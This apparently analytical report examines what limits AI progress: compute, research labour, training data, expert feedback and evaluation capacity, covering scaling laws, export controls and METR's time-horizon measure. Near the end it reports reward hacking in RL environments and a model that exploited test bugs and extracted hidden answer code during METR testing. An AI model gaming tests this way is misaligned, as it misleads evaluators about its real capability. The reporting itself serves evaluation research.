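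Money can't buy immediate delivery. The chips in that deal arrive in about 16 batches over more than a year. They also need buildings with a large power connection, permits and electrical equipment, and few developers control such sites. Anthropic is using five developers at once so it doesn't have to wait for one company to build all the sites. It also rents computing capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell competing AI products, and the prospectus warns that they could put their own needs first.

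AI companies also can't keep outbidding others for compute indefinitely. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world makes chips. To keep quadrupling their compute each year, the industry would then have to more than double its investment annually, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly then, since even flat spending would keep adding chips, and the chips keep improving.

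### Three uses for the same chips

A developer can use its chips to serve customers, run experiments, or do the final training run for a new model. OpenAI split its compute about equally between customers and research in 2025, counting final training runs as research. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training that year and $2.7 billion on serving customers, according to Epoch AI.

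These uses compete. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned a little over two dollars for every dollar it spent on compute. Some of that compute went to research and earned nothing at the time, so the compute that served customers must have earned more per dollar, about four dollars if research took half. Giving a researcher a thousand chips for a week therefore means giving up sales worth several times the rent on those chips.

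A surge in demand can make research more expensive even if the number of chips stays the same. Over a year or two the effect may reverse, because the revenue pays for more chips and makes lenders more willing to fund them. Companies also can't always move chips from serving customers to research. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own servers for its own customers, and OpenAI probably can't use those chips for research.

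All this is good evidence that compute limits how much AI developers can sell. It's weaker evidence that compute limits how capable the next model will be, because a lab short of chips might make more progress by choosing its experiments more carefully.

### Can researchers make up for missing experiments?

The question matters most to people who expect AI systems to take over AI research. If these systems can improve algorithms without extra chips, and better algorithms make them better researchers, each improvement could speed up the next. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion. A low elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour would stop it.

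Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, set the argument out with an equation for how fast algorithms improve:

Rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, K the compute available for experiments, L the amount of research labour, and F the constant-elasticity function. The exponent λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and θ is a scaling constant. Each proportional improvement makes the next one easier to find if φ is above 1, and harder if φ is below 1.

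When the elasticity is below 1, adding researchers can raise F only to its ceiling. Runaway growth then requires φ to be above 1, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible because a fixed team of human researchers would then eventually set off an explosion too. When the elasticity is above 1, runaway growth requires only that φ + λ exceed 1, which they consider possible.

The elasticity estimate uses 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering headcount, wages, chip rental prices and training compute. It is based on how much the labs increased their compute per employee as chips became cheaper relative to staff. The estimated value is 2.58, which would make compute and labour easy substitutes.

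Another estimate changes one assumption. It assumes that a researcher needs experiments near the size of the latest model, so the useful input is the number of such experiments a lab can run. The elasticity was then −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero is the law of the minimum.

The same history can support both answers. Suppose, for illustration, that compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages and a lab responds by using 380 times as much of it per researcher. This strong response to price gives an elasticity of 2.58. But suppose the largest training run has also grown 380-fold. The lab can then run only as many full-size experiments per researcher as before, and each one costs 38 times as much relative to wages. Since the lab has not replaced experiments with people despite the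 higher price, the implied elasticity is zero.

The second result also depends heavily on an assumption made for lack of data. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its spending between research and training in 2024, and from it they assumed that every lab's research compute was always a third of its training compute. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI spent more of its 2024 research budget on experiments than on final training runs, which is hard to reconcile with the one-third figure.

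They repeated both estimates under other assumptions:

| Version | Elasticity with compute as the input | Elasticity with full-size experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Data from 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Adjusted for local wage levels | 2.77 | 0.13 |

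Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 estimate falls on the other side of their theory's threshold of 1. With only 27 observations, it also can't be distinguished from 1, so the study can't settle whether researchers and compute are substitutes. Its main contribution is to point out that the answer depends on whether small experiments are good enough.

Tom Davidson's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) treats compute as one of the strongest objections to such an explosion but argues against a hard limit. One of its arguments is that economists' estimates of the elasticity come from ordinary industries that added more workers of the usual kind. Automated researchers could be smarter as well as more numerous, and so get more from their experiments by choosing better ones, catching bugs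 early and abandoning hopeless runs. Davidson also notes that algorithms have kept improving even though training runs have grown so quickly that labs can run fewer full-size experiments than they once could.

Sceptics reply that ideas must eventually be tested at scale, because some methods that help a small model do nothing for a large one. Better algorithms don't necessarily relieve the shortage either. A more efficient method reduces the compute an experiment needs to reach a given result, but it improves the frontier model equally, so Whitfill and Wu calculate that the number of full-size experiments stays the same. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* adds that each new generation of models could take months to train, however many researchers there are, though it finds plausible ways around both obstacles.

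With compute fixed, how far additional researchers can raise research effort depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two and on compute's share of research costs. OpenAI reportedly spent about $1 billion on research compute in 2024 and $700 million on salaries, which makes compute 59% of the total. If those shares reflect what each input contributes, an unlimited supply of free researchers would multiply OpenAI's research effort by 1.7 at an elasticity of 0.5, by about 8 at 0.8 and by about 120 at 0.9. A limit of 1.7 would rule out an explosion almost from the start, while one of 120 might not matter for years.

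However, the shares may mislead. For a lab with today's chips and one slow researcher, the formula would imply that a thousand excellent colleagues could speed up the lab only a few times over, which is absurd. The error comes from assuming that the lab's people and chips are in balance. Real labs have been adding chips much faster than staff, so they may also be further from balance than their accounts suggest and have more to gain from extra researchers.

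In the 2025 paper *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett estimated how much compute it took to develop 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half could have been developed on eight H100s, or with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Among the improvements that needed substantial compute, the requirement doubled every year. OpenAI's total compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, so the need for compute seems to have grown more slowly than the supply.

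Barnett's findings favour Davidson's side, at least for the past. But half of the innovations need not account for half of the total value, and those that require large experiments may matter most now. The evidence so far makes an elasticity of exactly zero unlikely but settles little else.

### When governments cut the supply

Restrictions on Chinese developers are the closest thing AI has to an experiment that removes one input. The United States bars the sale of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese companies, but for much of 2026 those companies could still legally rent them in other countries (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). In early November, Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, was reportedly looking for computing capacity in Europe (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*).

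A US rule that took effect on November 19 targeted this route by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster explains. Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia the same week, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

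The Business Times reported later in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas access entirely. The usual gap is six months, according to a Reuters report cited by Faisal (2026) in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but may not finish it until 2027.

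If releases take twice as long, compute is a necessary input that Moonshot can't quickly replace. To work out an elasticity, we would also need to know what share of its compute Moonshot lost, which nobody has published. If it lost half its chips, taking twice as long would mean it had found no substitute, but if it lost 90%, the same delay would mean it had found substitutes for much of the lost compute.

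Chinese developers also had much less compute to begin with. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, from November 2026, compares one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. The Chinese site has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work.

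The record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so that 7% of the record capacity puts the site about 27 months behind. Yet the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, made by Z.AI, is only six or seven months behind the best closed models. If capability followed compute in fixed proportions, we would expect the two delays to be much closer. One site is a poor guide to all the compute a country's developers can use, especially when they rent abroad, but the difference suggests that they have found a substitute for chips.

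The reports from November have obvious weaknesses as a test of the rule itself. They came out within days of the rule taking effect, and they describe what companies expect rather than what has happened. Z.AI was still training a model it had meant to release that month, so part of its delay must predate the rule. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* says that Moonshot mainly wanted chips for serving customers, so losing access to those data centres might hurt its sales more than its research. Chinese companies may also have got around the earlier ban. In July, a senior White House official accused Moonshot of using banned Blackwell chips in Thailand, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

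The most serious problem is that Chinese developers were losing a second input at the same time. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the same official accused Moonshot of doing this on a large scale with Anthropic's Fable. OpenAI and Anthropic have since tightened their defences against it. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes the delays to both the chip curbs and the crackdown. Chinese developers may have been using distillation to make up for much of their lack of chips. If so, they have lost compute and its best substitute together, and we can't tell from the delays how much of the damage comes from a shortage of chips and how much from a shortage of data.

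## Is data or human feedback the limiting input?

Data is the easiest of the five inputs to test because researchers can train hundreds of small models, varying the amount of text while holding model size fixed. Their results contradict a strict law of the minimum for text, although practice environments for AI agents, another kind of training data, come close to fitting it. Nobody has run comparable experiments on human feedback. Prices and spending suggest that developers can buy plenty of ordinary expert labour but have more trouble buying good tasks with reliable graders.

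### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known test comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. They recorded each model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, and fitted this formula:

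L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is that from limited training text. The original constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

Under a strict law of the minimum, only the larger of the formula's size and text terms would count, so only the scarcer input would affect the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues' own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which makes the size term 0.083 and the text term 0.163. Text would therefore be the limiting input, and a bigger model would not help. But in the fitted formula, doubling either input lowers the loss, by about 0.029 for tokens and about 0.018 for parameters.

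Small differences in loss matter. An earlier model, Gopher, had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, using about as much compute. The formula predicts a loss only 0.06 higher for Gopher than for Chinchilla, yet Chinchilla scored over seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad exam for language models.

Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so doubling either one roughly doubles the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more text. They concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, and that most large models of the time had been trained on far too little text for their size.

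### The corrected constants

The formula has held up, but its constants needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered about 240 of the training runs from the coloured dots in a published chart and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the text term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The old constants implied that the best mix was about 70 tokens per parameter, while the new ones imply about 20, which is the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla.

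With the corrected constants, text no longer looks scarcer than model size for Chinchilla, since doubling either one lowers the loss by about 0.017. Hoffmann and colleagues had chosen the proportions of text and model size that made the best use of their compute, which evens out the two shortages, as Gorban's cooper would have done.

The table also applies the corrected constants to two less balanced models. The figures for Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, come from the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Llama 3 8B was trained on different text from Chinchilla, so its row is only a rough guide.

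| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Fall in loss if parameters double | Fall in loss if tokens double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1 | 0.011 | 0.030 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 0.037 | 0.007 |

The formula resembles a minimum when one term is much larger than the other. If a model with 70 billion parameters had only 1 billion tokens, doubling the text would lower the loss by 0.24, about fourteen times as much as doubling the parameters. Its developer could treat text as the limiting input and lose very little. But the formula is least reliable at such extremes. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because the runs' losses were much higher than the formula predicts.

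The exponents also determine how easily a bigger model can substitute for text. If a and b are equal, the formula is equivalent to a constant-elasticity function, with an elasticity of substitution of 1/(1 + a). If both are 0.35, the elasticity is about 0.74, which allows some substitution. But with a fixed amount of text, no model, however large, can get its loss below E + B/D^b.

### What later work changed

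Developers no longer follow the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter. The rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects billions of requests may prefer a small model trained on far more tokens, such as Llama 3 8B.

The two terms also don't simply add, as Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found in *Skaling*. If they did, extra text would help a small model as much as a large one. In the 404 training runs they examined, raising size and text together lowered the loss by more than the two separate effects combined. Raising the sum of the two terms to a power cut the formula's errors on larger runs by a factor of 1.5 to 3 in most of their tests. The old formula was least accurate where size and text were most out of proportion. The extra power doesn't by itself change how much text can make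 up for a smaller model, so the evidence against a strict minimum still holds.

The constants have held up. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted the 2022 data and got almost the same values as Besiroglu and colleagues, though more flexible statistical methods fit the data better than the formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the constants barely changed under three ways of counting parameters.

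The right ratio of training data to model size depends on what the model is learning, so there is no single recipe as there is for phytoplankton. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) reports exponents of 0.49 for parameters and 0.30 for tokens, based on 117 training runs on computer code. These imply that a developer who doubles the size of a model should roughly triple its training data, whereas for ordinary text doubling the data is about right.

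### Can compute stretch a fixed supply of text?

All these formulas assume that fresh text is available. When it runs out, a developer can train on the same text again or have an AI model paraphrase it. Both methods use extra compute in place of new data.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured how much repeating training text helps. They counted each reused token as a fraction of a fresh one, and estimated that fraction by training models with 14 million to 600 million parameters. The fraction falls as models grow, and it falls with each pass until further passes add almost nothing. By their formula, at 20 tokens per parameter, repeating a body of text without limit is equivalent to having roughly 15 times as much fresh text for a model with 30 million parameters, but only 5 times as much for one with 600 million. If the trend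 continued up to 70 billion parameters, it would be equivalent to about 1.5 times as much.

That last step goes more than a hundredfold beyond the largest model they trained. Qin and colleagues also expect paraphrasing to become ineffective at 7 billion parameters and above. But they used a small model to write the paraphrases, and a better model might produce more useful text.

They divide training into three regimes. A run is compute-bound while more training on reused text still helps, data-bound when only fresh text would help, and model-bound when only a larger model would. This resembles Liebig's barrel, except that a run passes gradually from one regime to the next.

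Too much compute can even do harm, whereas in the law of the minimum a surplus of one input is only useless. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), researchers trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens. Repeating the text helped at first, but after enough passes the models began to overfit, learning the quirks of that text at the expense of predicting new text, and the loss rose. Making the model larger also eventually raised the loss.

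### How much software progress is really better data?

Developers can improve their data without adding to it. In its Gradient Updates newsletter, Epoch AI defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Its best guess is that this compute falls tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold.

At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should have been about a million times more efficient to train than GPT-2, released nearly six years earlier. Their designs aren't different enough to explain such a gain, so Epoch AI suspects that much of it comes from better data. Developers used to train on raw web pages, and now use heavily filtered text, much of it written by AI and aimed at the tasks they care about. Distillation also helps. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute,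 not counting the compute used to train the teacher.

A rival explanation is that some algorithms save more compute in larger training runs. In one set of experiments, the Transformer, the standard design for language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design in small runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. Some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may therefore come from using a few old ones at greater scale. Epoch AI thinks both explanations matter but isn't sure that together they account for the whole gain. Better data fits the recent evidence more closely, because models kept improving during a year in which training compute grew little.

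If Epoch AI is right, the algorithm quality in Whitfill and Wu's equation partly reflects data quality, and some of the progress they attribute to researchers and experiments came from buying and cleaning data.

### Would a data shortage stop progress?

Forethought distinguishes between having too little data of a familiar kind, having data of too low a quality, and having no data at all on some skill. It accepts that the first two shortages are already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs, and that the third could delay the automation of AI research. There is plenty of code to learn from, but there are few records of good researchers deciding which experiments to run.

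Forethought doesn't expect any data shortage to stop AI systems from speeding up AI research once they can do it. Software progress reduces the compute and data needed for the same result, so it doesn't depend on an ever-growing supply of either. Data quality is a harder problem than quantity, because developers now improve their data by collecting what human experts already know, and an AI system better than any expert would have to create its own examples. Forethought expects this to slow each step by about the same proportion, and would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the total time.

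Epoch AI's account of software progress makes that argument harder to accept. If much of the past gain came from collecting human expertise, forecasts that extend the trend rely on a source that runs out as AI overtakes the experts. Whether progress accelerates then depends on whether the handicap stays the same from one step to the next. Suppose that, without any data problem, three successive improvements would take 12, 8 and 5.3 months. With a constant handicap that makes each take 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, so progress still accelerates. If the handicap compounds, multiplying the times by 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4, each improvement takes 18 months and progress no longer accelerates.

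Forethought gives no measurement that rules out the second case, but it points out that in many fields data has been approaching the level of the best humans for some time, perhaps without slowing progress, which would suggest the effect is small. It also argues that setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it, so AI systems should be able to make training material harder than anything people have written.

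### From ratings to practice environments

In the classic way to train on human feedback, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training needs far more judgements than people can supply, so developers use these comparisons to train a second network, a reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. The main model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A modest number of human comparisons can guide a very large amount of training this way, but the main model also learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

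Ratings lose their value once the answers are too difficult for raters to judge. Developers have therefore turned to specialists, and to work that takes longer than choosing between two answers. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to imitate. Experts also write scoring guides, which break a judgement into points that a grader can check. For a legal memo, the points might include whether it cites the right statute and mentions a missed deadline.

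The newest product is the practice environment, which combines a copy of a piece of software, tasks to do in it, and a grader. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, more than 35 companies sell these environments. A copy of a website such as DoorDash's often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment companies for *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*. The interviewees reported growing demand for environments that cover office work, such as filing reports and editing spreadsheets.

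The law of the minimum works better for agentic reinforcement learning than it does for text. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the number of environments and tasks while keeping the amount of practice nearly constant. When there were few environments, adding tasks brought almost no improvement. A new environment makes the model cope with unfamiliar tools and responses, which another task in a familiar environment cannot do. A developer that bought 10,000 tasks on the same five websites would probably waste most of the money.

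Developers have no equivalent of the Chinchilla formula for reinforcement learning. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested two formulas that predict performance from the compute spent on reinforcement learning. Their forecasts for mathematics were reliable up to about twice the compute already used, but those for coding and planning were less reliable.

### What expert feedback costs

In October 2026, recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers up to $400 an hour to train AI models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report. Condensed matter physicists could earn $170 and software engineers up to $120. Lawyers and physicists are expensive to hire anyway, so these rates don't prove a shortage.

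Mercor, which recruits such people for AI labs, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. About 91% of that revenue came from model developers, and Mercor paid about two thirds of it to its contractors. These figures come from *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company's network has more than five million experts. If they had shared the first half's payments equally, each would have received about $80, less than an hour's pay at any of the rates above. Most of them must be doing little or no work, so Mercor isn't short of people in general, though it may well be short of particular specialists.

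Developers could also afford to pay much more. Barber and Denain cite a 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. By the third quarter of 2026, $1 billion covered about nine days of Anthropic's compute bill. An input can be important even when the bill for it is small, as with Germany's gas. But if money alone could relieve a serious shortage of expert feedback, a company this rich would probably have spent more.

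Labs don't seem to be spending a growing share of their money on experts either. Anthropic's quarterly compute bill in mid-2026 was about three times its 2025 average, while Mercor's revenue grew 70%. The comparison is rough because it covers only one buyer and one seller, and labs also use other suppliers. Meta stopped working with Mercor after a security breach in March.

Companies that sell environments argue that labs spend too little on them. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model attempts each task 64 times per training run, using 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million. That comes to $480 per run, or $2,400 if five runs use the task. A lab that saves a few hundred dollars by buying a poor task could waste thousands of dollars' worth of compute. The logic is sound, but the total depends on the token price. If running the model costs the lab only a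 fifth of that price, the five-run total falls to $480. A high compute bill also doesn't show that a more expensive task would teach the model more.

### When AI writes the feedback

A language model can do much of this work. It can rate answers against written principles, draft scoring guides, build tasks and grade attempts. Even Mercor, which sells human expertise, spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, according to Foody.

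How far AI-written tasks relieve the shortage depends on how long they take to check. Suppose an expert needs ten hours to write a good task but only one hour to check a task written by an AI model, and rejects half of the tasks checked. Each accepted task then takes two hours of expert time, so the same experts can supply five times as many. But if the flaws are subtle and each check takes four hours, with half still rejected, an accepted task takes eight hours, and the experts can supply only 25% more. In both cases, the experts now spend nearly all of their time checking tasks instead of writing them.

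People who build environments describe this second kind of difficulty. Barber and Denain's interviewees named reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing the task, as a top concern. Preventing it takes many rounds of revision. They also found it hard to maintain quality as the number of people building tasks grew. The interviews don't show how many hours the checking takes, and some interviewees sell environments for a living.

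Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger model in its *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) family. Each training step used 25,000 attempts, far too many for people to grade, so Xiaomi relied on automated graders. It also checked its coding tasks in several stages before training, since a flaw in a single task could distort training many times over.

Demand for experts has kept growing even though AI feedback is now common. In November 2026, The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reported that Mercor planned to open an office in Asia, partly to serve Chinese developers. Cheaper feedback may add to the demand, because a lab that can train on more tasks needs to check more of them. AI-written feedback has probably saved the most expert time in mathematics and coding, where a program can often verify the answer. For a legal memo or a business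 plan, a lab still needs someone who can tell whether the scoring guide rewards good work.

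## Is evaluation capacity the limiting input?

Evaluation is used to supply the signal that improves a model during training, as an expert's scoring guide does, and to find out what the finished model can do and whether it is safe. A shortage of evaluation for training would slow capability gains. The evidence is much stronger for a shortage of the second kind, which would leave developers with models they can build but can't vouch for.

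### Do models improve fastest where answers are easy to check?

A hard sudoku takes a long time to solve and a few seconds to check, but checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (July 2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier it is to check a result, the easier it is to train AI to produce it, and that AI will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to check. Wei calls this the verifier's law.

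By Wei's definition, a task is easy to check if it meets five conditions:

- Answers are objectively right or wrong.
- A check takes seconds.
- Many answers can go through the check at once.
- The result of the check closely matches the real quality of the answer.
- The check can rank good answers as well as pass or fail them.

Reinforcement learning on Xiaomi's scale needs a grader of roughly this kind.

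Preparation can make a task easier to check. Competition problems and programs become easy to mark once somebody has written down the answers to the problems and good tests for the programs. This preparation is part of evaluation capacity, so the verifier's law implies that a shortage of it will hold back capability.

Two well-known tests allow a rough check of the claim. FrontierMath, run by Epoch AI, consists of mathematics problems with definite answers, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and people judge whether each result is at least as good as a professional's.

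| Test | Grader | Best score at launch | Best score in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | A program that compares answers | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | People who compare finished work | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |

The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported the latest FrontierMath score, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved on a revised version of the tier. Anthropic published the latest Remote Labor Index score when it released Claude Fable 5.2.

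Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, even though its tasks are hard to check. A strict version of the verifier's law, under which AI improves only on tasks that are easy to check, is therefore wrong.

The weaker claim that easy checking makes progress faster fits the numbers better. Percentage scores on the two tests are hard to compare because they can't exceed 100%, but odds (successes per failure) have no upper limit. The odds rose about 770-fold on Tier 4, from 0.05 to 41, and 27-fold on the Remote Labor Index, from 0.026 to 0.70. On a logarithmic scale, the second increase was about half the first, over nearly the same time. This comparison is rough because one more solved problem changes the odds a lot when a score is near 100%. But the gap also appears within one model, GPT-6 Astra, which solved almost all of Tier 4 but scored only about 21% on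 the Remote Labor Index in Anthropic's table.

However, the tests differ in more than their graders. Freelance projects often involve images, video or design software, while mathematics problems don't. In January 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, noted that models could handle mathematics tasks about as long as the software tasks it usually sets, but that the visual computer tasks they could handle were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR attributed this to causes such as poor perception. It has little to do with a lack of graders, since a program can often check whether an agent filled in the right form. Poor perception may also explain some of the gap between the two tests.

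METR has also tested models on work that requires judgement and that no program can grade, such as designing new AI evaluations, which its own researchers then scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

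This could happen in at least three ways. Work that needs a human judge often has parts that a program can check, such as whether a game runs or a file opens. Developers also pay experts to write scoring guides for such work. Skills learned on easily checked tasks may also carry over to other tasks. In the first two cases, developers have made the work easier to check, so evaluation could still be limiting where they haven't. If skills carry over widely, a shortage of graders matters much less. The scores alone can't show which of these explanations apply.

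### How METR measures task length

For the second job of evaluation, the most closely watched measure is METR's time horizon. The method in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* starts with people. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time people needed. In a simple form, the curve is:

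p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If h is two hours and b is 1, the agent should succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have a 50% chance of solving every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

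*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), by November 2026 GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take people about a working week, and the doubling time was roughly 3.6 months.

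### When models reach the top of the scale

A test is saturated when the best models score so highly that it can no longer separate them or show the upper limit of what they can do. METR reports that in January 2026 it enlarged its collection of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, though only to 31. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

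The formula explains why. Suppose the ten longest tasks in a test each take people 16 hours, and b is still 1. A model that solves eight of the ten has a horizon of 64 hours, and one that solves nine has a horizon of 144 hours. Solving one more task more than doubles the estimate, and the test has no tasks as long as either estimate.

Cheating can make the problem far worse. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any other public model METR had tried with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

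| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. Without a usable result from its own main test, METR relied on the long-term trend and on scores from other tests, which OpenAI had supplied.

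Errors in the human times also affect horizon estimates. In March 2026 METR estimated that correcting for them might reduce the best models' horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for people's failed attempts would instead raise horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

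None of the variations ErnestScribbler tried changed the doubling time by more than 10%. If every task is mislabelled by the same factor, the trend line moves up or down but its slope stays the same. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of what any one model can do. A company deciding whether to release a particular model needs evidence of what that model can do.

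The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### What longer tests cost

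METR could extend the range by adding longer tasks, but someone has to write them and measure how long they take people. Having three people attempt each of 40 new tasks, each one working week long, would take 4,800 hours of skilled work. At $120 an hour, the top rate that recruiters were offering software engineers for AI training in October 2026, this would cost $576,000, excluding the cost of designing the tasks and of attempts that people abandon.

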